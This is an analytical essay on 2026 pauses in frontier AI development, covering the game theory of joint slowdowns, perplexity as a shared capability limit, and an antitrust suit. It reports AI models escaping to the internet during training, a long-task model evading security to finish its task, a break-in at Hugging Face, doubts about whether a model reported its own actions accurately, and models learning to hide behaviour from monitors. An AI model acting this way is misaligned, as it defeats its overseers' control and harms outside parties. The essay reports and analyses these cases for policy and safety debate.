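Astra's delay is harder to measure because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow the model's development and release until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 11 September it had launched the model. The public waited at most five weeks after the announcement, and some of that time might have passed anyway.

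In late September OpenAI also halted the roll-out of a new model that did not meet its safety threshold. The concerns were whether the model stayed within the limits of its task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was worth it.

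A slowdown lasting years would do much more harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a delay. He argues for slowing down anyway, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He does not estimate how many people would die or how much the risk would fall, so the essay leaves open whether a slowdown would be worth it.

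### What the pauses fixed

OpenAI's pauses led to several lasting changes, including wider monitoring, offline training and a faster way to stop a run. The company might have made all these changes without pausing, but engineers find it easier to rebuild a research environment when nobody is using it, and researchers who want to resume their experiments have a reason to help.

Defenders also gained up to five weeks to prepare before the launch, because OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical cyber ability the morning after it reached that conclusion. They would have had no time if OpenAI had kept the finding to itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be open with the public and with security specialists. A few weeks is enough time to install updates and limit access to important systems, but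 far too little to repair all the software that such a model could attack.

The September incident is the best evidence of what the summer pause achieved, and it suggests that the pause improved detection much more than containment. A model in training reached the internet 33 days after OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards, so the safeguards did not prevent a repeat. But the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken about two weeks to discover the attack on Hugging Face. According to 杨, OpenAI also judged the September incident less severe.

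OpenAI may have restarted RL training too early. In its August announcement, after training had resumed, the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the new security requirements, so at least part of that work was unfinished at the restart.

One recurrence is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If they occur at random with a steady average frequency, a 33-day wait for the first is consistent with an average gap of anywhere from nine days to three and a half years. The better monitoring also complicates comparison with the summer, because OpenAI would now notice incidents it might have missed then.

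The recurrence does support a criticism thezvi made in July, when OpenAI restored its long-task model. The newsletter praised the company for withdrawing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that OpenAI had fixed only the symptoms, because the model still put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and OpenAI was relying on monitors to catch it. If models keep looking for ways around their limits, a more capable one is likely to find some that the repairs missed. The September model was different, but it behaved as this argument predicts, even though OpenAI's training already penalised such behaviour.

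### How long an ability stays scarce

Restricting access protects people from misuse only while criminals can't get a similar ability elsewhere. The release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 gives a starting point for estimating how long that protection lasts.

| Event | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|
| An unauthorised group begins using Mythos Preview | Same day |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 days |
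| OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | 80 days |
| OpenAI concludes that Astra may have Critical cyber ability | 122 days |
| OpenAI has launched Astra | 157 days or less |
| Many other companies have similar models, if Anthropic's June forecast is right | About 8 to 14 months |

These models are not equally capable, and nobody ran the same tests on all of them. The dates suggest that Anthropic's nearest rival needed about three to four months to build a comparable model. That rival also restricted its models, so most criminals would have to wait for a similar model from a developer that has weaker safeguards or publishes its weights.

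Eight to 14 months is a reasonable guess for that wait, but a weak one, because it rests on one company's forecast. A chip shortage could make it longer. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of a frontier model and believes democratic countries have a substantial lead over China in it. The wait could be much shorter if thieves steal the weights or rivals train their own models on a restricted model's answers. Once any developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the ability permanently stops being scarce.

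According to Anthropic, other models could already do what Fable 5 was shown to do when its safeguards were bypassed. If so, forcing Fable 5 offline deprived its customers of a useful model while barely limiting what criminals could do.

Pausing a model's training reduces its developer's lead, but restricting who may use the model does not. If the nearest rival is three to four months behind and keeps working, a 25-day pause uses up between a fifth and a third of the lead. With the same lead, a company that paused alone for a year would end up eight or nine months behind. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is therefore far longer than any single company could pause without losing its lead.

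### Why each developer continues

A simple game theory example shows the problem. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each result is for each developer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

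If developer B pauses, developer A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −1 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains by continuing.

Now suppose that continuing also carries a risk of a serious accident, with an expected cost of 1.5 to the developer that continues.

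| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2.5 |
| **A continues** | A gets 2.5, B gets −1 | A gets −0.5, B gets −0.5 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too (3 rather than 2.5). If B continues, A still does better by continuing (−0.5 rather than −1). Both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes. The developers will both pause if they trust each other; otherwise they will both continue, even though both then expect to lose.

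How much trust they need depends on the cost of an accident. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses and *c* the expected cost of an accident. A developer expects 4*p* − 1 from pausing and 3*p* + 1 − *c* from continuing, so pausing is better when

*p* > 2 − *c*

With *c* at 1.5, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. With *c* at 1.2, that threshold rises to 80%. Outside inspections can make a developer confident enough to pause. When *c* is below 1, a developer should continue even if it is certain its rival will pause, and only a penalty for continuing would change that. When *c* is above 2, a developer should pause whatever its rival does.

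Trust is harder with more developers. If developer A is 90% sure that each rival will pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pause is 90% with one rival, 59% with five and 48% with seven. If a single defector could take the whole advantage, then with seven rivals A would continue rather than pause.

The example also shows why developers may take too much risk. Each developer counts only the damage it would bear itself, but an accident can also harm others, as the July break-in at another company did. If an accident would do 3 units of damage and the developer expects to bear a quarter of it, *c* is only 0.75 and the developer continues. Laws that make developers pay for harm to others would raise *c* and could make a pause attractive even without an agreement.

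Anthropic has described its own position similarly. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A developer in the second table faces the same choice.

OpenAI nevertheless paused alone in the summer. Its pauses were short, so it lost far less than the −1 in the example, and continuing had drawbacks besides accidents. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The example therefore applies better to a year-long slowdown than to a two-week repair.

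### The calls for a joint slowdown

Before the incidents of 2026, OpenAI had proposed that the leading developers agree on shared safety principles, and had suggested that the world might have to decide whether the whole field should slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if this became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The request did not commit their employers to slowing down.

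The chief executives went further in September. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei wrote in his essay, published on 12 September, that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

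Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He does not want to halt training.

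Altman promised to adopt one of the proposals and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). None of the companies accepted a specific limit on its own progress that day. Starting with evaluators makes sense in this case because a developer can give them access before anyone agrees to a limit, and each developer that does so gives its rivals more reason to trust it.

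### A common measure of progress

An agreement to slow down needs a measure that every company calculates in the same way. On 23 November, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Pachocki wanted industry-wide limits based on such a measure. He suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

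Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and at one in four it is 4. A lower score means better prediction, and scores tend to fall as developers train larger models on more data.

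A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* adds that the limits could rise as people become more capable and as confidence in safety grows. OpenAI also decided to publish how its perplexity scores had changed over time and proposed using the measure alongside other tests.

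Perplexity has an advantage for the first check that OpenAI wants, on how well people can monitor a model. The company's researchers had found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A fall in perplexity could therefore be a sign that monitoring is about to become harder.

Perplexity is much less suited to measuring the effects of RL training, the subject of most of OpenAI's pauses. RL rewards success at tasks, so a model can become far better at attacking computers while its predictions of ordinary text hardly improve. Companies could also lower their scores by training on the test passages, or make scores hard to compare by dividing text into tokens differently. An inspector would need to keep the test passages secret and calculate scores per character instead of per token. Even then, companies could use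 the score to decide when to stop and check a model, but not to determine whether they had passed the check.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's proposals.

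*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also traces the alleged coordination back to July. The employees' statement had mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to hold back together, not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation.

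OpenAI's pauses appear to be on the permitted side of that line. It stopped training in response to its own incidents, and the first halt came weeks before Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs would also have to prove an agreement, and public messages of support are weaker evidence of one than a shared limit would be. An agreement with clear limits and inspections would do the most for safety, but if the companies signed one, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

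Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would endanger the public. The court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, for example by showing that common tests help customers compare products, but that argument is easier to make for a testing standard than for a limit on the pace of development.

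The plaintiffs' suspicion is also reasonable in principle. The first table above could also describe two shops deciding whether to keep their prices high. Both do better if neither cuts prices, but their customers pay more. A safety agreement differs from a cartel only if continuing would do enough harm to other people, so somebody other than the companies should judge the evidence of that harm.

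Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies could begin without an exemption or new law. He is probably right about publishing test results or admitting evaluators, but a waiver would make limits on progress much safer legally. The Lawfare article had argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law was already discouraging companies from working together on safety.

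### Longer halts or limited use

Some critics think companies should have paused for longer, or should not be the ones to decide. The thezvi newsletter compared OpenAI's long-task model to an employee who keeps trying to get round the company's security, and argued that such a model should lose access permanently. It also suggested that a developer may have to abandon a training run and start again, because training against each new failure could teach a model to hide its behaviour. OpenAI moved closer to this view in September, when it abandoned the run.

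Commenting on the halted roll-out, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down was not the point and that governments should set enforceable rules. The September incident supports the case for outside control, because OpenAI had set its own condition for restarting in August and the condition proved too weak. The incident doesn't show that a longer pause would have helped, since another month would have been useful only if engineers had used it to find the fault they missed in the first two weeks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly described pacing as giving companies "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes.

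One argument against pausing is that developers learn more from limited use of a model than from stopping it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances through deployment as well as theory. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about today's risks. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

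The long-task model is good evidence for this view, since limited use by staff revealed a fault that its tests had missed. But this kind of learning depends on the limits holding. OpenAI also learned a great deal from the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

Baronchelli proposed slowing deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. This is sensible when customers are the ones causing the danger or exposed to it. It would not have prevented the incidents of July or September, which both happened during research. He also warned that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so the research itself would sometimes need large and therefore riskier experiments.

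### Publicity and protection from rivals

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful, or to encourage rules that only large companies can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares when they called for a slowdown. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

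The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the speeches because pausing meant giving something up. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models and published accounts of embarrassing failures. According to thezvi, it did not announce its report on the long-task model from its main account, for fear that people would take it for hype. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about disaster, so these investors thought the warnings were bad for business.

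In June Amodei had also asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the government used export controls to force his own company's models offline, which shows that such a power can also affect the company that asks for it.

Supporters of a rule may still have mixed motives, and a rule can favour large companies even if its supporters are sincere. Monitoring costs are roughly proportional to the work, so they affect small and large developers about equally, but fixed costs weigh more heavily on small ones. Anthropic's case for why it did not need to pause ran to 186 pages, and a small company would struggle to write such a document or host a team of evaluators for months. Rules that apply only to highly capable models would spare most small companies while still covering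 the few whose models are dangerous enough to matter.

### Whether less careful developers gain

Trump's main objection was that a slowdown would give away America's lead over China. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. The timing estimates above partly support this objection. Any American company that paused alone for a year would lose its lead over its nearest rival. If American companies paused together for a year, a Chinese developer less than a year behind could catch up.

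The estimates do not support the same objection to short pauses. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months and still launched Astra between the two halts. Spending a few weeks repairing a research environment may even protect the lead, since an escaped model or a thief could give the company's most valuable work to others.

A rival that skips these repairs gains speed but risks an accident, as in the second table. Others are also at risk, because a model that escapes from a careless developer can attack a careful one's customers. Careful developers therefore benefit from their rivals' safeguards, and gain something by sharing what they learn from a pause, even with companies that refuse to stop. Trump and President Xi Jinping took a small step toward such sharing in the same week as OpenAI's second halt, when they agreed to exchange information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to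 keep the technology safe.
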